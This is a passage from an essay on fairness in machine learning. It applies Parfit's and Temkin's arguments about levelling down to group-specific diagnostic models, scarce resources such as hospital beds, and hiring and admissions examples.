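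A defender of the constraint might answer that doctors may not harm some patients to help others, even when doing so would reduce the total harm. Parfit considers a similar rule against killing one person as a means of saving many. He doubts that such a rule could forbid redistributing a windfall, because taking someone's surplus neither injures them nor uses them as a means. Model 1 lies between these cases. A missed cancer is much more like an injury than a lost windfall, but the extra errors in A are a side effect, not the means by which B gains.

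A hospital can often avoid this trade-off by keeping the ERM model for group A and using Model 1 for group B, which gives error rates of 10% and 14%. Group B still has 600 fewer errors, and group A is no worse off. The conflict remains only if the hospital cannot use different models for different groups, or if the benefit is scarce.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different standard, which they call "levelling up". The developer sets a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as detecting 75% of cancers. Suppose ERM detects 85% in A and 65% in B:

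| Cancers detected in A and B | Meets the 75% minimum? | Meets the no-harm constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 76% | Yes | No |
| 86%, 66% | No | Yes |
| 85%, 76% | Yes | Yes |

A minimum detection rate does more for a badly served group than the no-harm constraint, which would let group B stay at 65%. But the minimum rate also lets group A lose accuracy where that is necessary to help B. And a developer can reach it by flagging more people, so false alarms need a limit too.

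### Is equality worth anything if it helps nobody?

Using ERM for A and Model 1 for B leaves a gap of 4 points, while using Model 1 for everyone leaves a gap of 3. Someone who prefers the smaller gap has to accept 100 more errors in A that don't benefit B. Parfit called the problem with this preference the Levelling Down Objection.

The levelling down objection applies to people who think that inequality is bad in itself, whom Parfit calls Telic Egalitarians. If they are right, any reduction in inequality is in one way an improvement, however it comes about. Many people find it absurd that it would be in any way better if a disaster destroyed the extra resources of the better-off, or if someone blinded the sighted so that they were no better off than the blind.

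Parfit points out that most egalitarians can agree that blinding people would be wrong, because they also care about welfare. The objection therefore has to be that nothing about the result would be good.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some are, because it is less unfair. He would not blind anyone to bring it about, because he thinks equality matters somewhat but is not all that matters.

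Temkin traces the objection's appeal to an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse (or better) than another in any respect unless it is worse (or better) for someone. He rejects it by comparing two worlds. In the first, decent citizens and vicious thugs all have great lives. In the second, the decent citizens have good lives and the thugs have poor ones. Everyone is better off in the first world, but Temkin thinks it is worse with respect to justice.

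He also argues that the Priority View conflicts with the thinking behind the Slogan. Supporters of the Priority View say that giving a benefit to a worse-off person makes the outcome better than giving the same benefit to a better-off person would, even though the worse-off person gains no more from it.

Parfit thinks the objection has "great force" but is not decisive. Parfit (2012) later rejects the common defence that an egalitarian theory only needs to give the right verdict overall, because a theory can also be implausible in what it counts as making an outcome better.

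Another option is to drop the belief that inequality is bad in itself and treat equality as a matter of how people ought to act. Parfit calls this view Deontic Egalitarianism. On one version, people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others lowered to theirs. This is close to fairness without harm.

The debate strongly supports rejecting Model 3. Even egalitarians like Temkin, who see something good in levelling down, need not think it right overall. Only Parfit's "Strong Egalitarians" believe that extra inequality can make an outcome worse on balance when it is worse for nobody. But the levelling-down objection applies only to losses that benefit no one, so it does not count against Model 1, which raises A's errors by 100 and prevents 600 in B. The no-harm constraint is broader and also rules out losses that benefit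 others a great deal.

A narrower gap may still help someone if equality itself has good effects. For example, if members of group B avoided a clinic because they knew its model served them worse, closing the gap might bring them back for treatment. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider several possible justifications for levelling down, but find that fair machine learning researchers do not measure and report what is needed to support one.

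### Levelling down without breaking the constraint

A model can meet the no-harm constraint and still perform worse for a group than it had to. This happened in the third trial of FairSDE on the Harvard-GF eye scans, where the groups were the two sexes. The table gives AUCs on the test data.

| Selection in trial 3 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM for both groups | 80.45% | 82.02% | 1.57 points |
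| Integer program (expert for group 1, ERM for group 2) | 82.17% | 82.02% | 0.15 points |
| Greedy rule (experts for both groups) | 82.17% | 83.13% | 0.95 points |

The integer program left no group worse off than ERM did, but it rejected an expert that would have raised group 2's AUC by 1.11 points without making group 1 worse off. In a thousand pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from group 2, that expert would have ranked about 11 more pairs correctly. The greedy rule chose it, so the expert must have performed better on the validation data too.

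To avoid widening the gap, the program held back the better-served group, which then ended up with the lower AUC. The greedy rule's selection was at least as good for both groups, and it also narrowed the gap compared with ERM. One trial with 900 test patients cannot establish that the 1.11-point difference is real. Still, the program can rule out a real gain because it would widen the gap.

Requiring developers to choose a Pareto optimal model from those that meet the no-harm constraint would prevent this. Non-maleficence cannot justify the added requirement, because no group falls below the baseline even without it, but beneficence can. Ustun and colleagues take beneficence to mean giving each group the most accurate model possible.

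### Beds, loans and jobs

A hospital can use an accurate model for one group without taking accuracy away from another. But one group can gain hospital beds, or places in the Kansas outreach programme, only if another loses them. Mittelstadt and colleagues also distinguish scarce goods from those that one person can have without depriving another.

Suppose an ERM model assigns 100 beds, 60 to group A and 40 to group B. If harm to a group means fewer beds, the no-harm constraint requires at least 60 for A and at least 40 for B. These minimums add up to 100, so the division between the groups can't change, however unfair it is. A better model could still choose more suitable patients within each group.

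Lipton and colleagues describe a one-sided alternative in which everyone in the disadvantaged group whom the original rule would have accepted must still be accepted, but members of the advantaged group may lose their places. Whether that is justified depends on why the advantaged group had more places to begin with, such as greater need or past discrimination, so it can't be decided from error rates.

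Some diagnoses also affect who receives a scarce resource. If a new model finds more kidney failure in group B, more patients from that group will join the waiting list for a transplant, and patients from group A may wait longer. A developer who compares only diagnostic errors would report that nobody was worse off.

### The case against treating people by group

Giving each group its own model avoids many trade-offs, but two patients with otherwise identical records can then get different results because of their sex or race. In American employment law, decisions based on such characteristics can be illegal discrimination. Lipton and colleagues, who defend treating groups differently, concede that doing so may sometimes be discrimination in itself. Their example is Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education but also face discrimination there, so it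 is unclear which way a correction should go.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by using group membership during training but hiding it from the finished model. Lipton and colleagues show that such a model can still treat people differently by group, and less sensibly. They simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past chances of being hired had depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to equalise hiring rates, but unable to see applicants' sex when making decisions, favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired, and helped some long-haired men.

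The same thing happened, on a smaller scale, with the applications to the master's programme. The constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those applicants were women, the group it was supposed to help. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the most it could achieve. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and could make the rates almost equal if accuracy fell by less than one more point.

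Separate thresholds also keep the ranking within each group, so a woman never loses her place to another woman with a lower score. Separate models can change the scores themselves, so they don't guarantee this. Lipton and colleagues also assume complete knowledge of the population in their proofs, and they note that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can make the benefits hard to achieve.

The objection to different treatment is weaker in medicine, where doctors routinely take age and sex into account. Race is more controversial, as the kidney formulas show. Ustun and colleagues argue that a model that treats groups differently should do so in the best interest of each group. The no-harm constraint also gives every group a reason to accept a model that uses its members' personal information.

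### What a group's gain means for its members

That reason may not convince every member. Ustun and colleagues write that their guarantees ensure that the majority of each group would prefer its assigned model. A lower average error rate does not ensure this if people know more about themselves than their group. Suppose a group of 1,000 contains two kinds of patient, whom the sensitive attributes do not distinguish:

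| Patients | Error, pooled model | Error, group's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 with a rare form of the disease | 20% | 15% |
| 600 with the common form | 10% | 12% |
| Whole group | 14% | 13.2% |

The group's error rate falls, but 60% of its members face a higher risk of error. If those members knew which form they had, they would prefer the pooled model.

In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi discuss a principle of fairness that requires actual individuals to have equal chances of a good, such as an accurate prediction. They argue that criteria that compare performance between groups cannot be read as applications of that principle. The no-harm constraint also compares group averages, so it does not protect individual chances either.

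A rule that protected every individual prediction would be too strict to be useful. It would forbid a developer from introducing any new error while correcting existing ones, and almost any retrained model makes some new errors.
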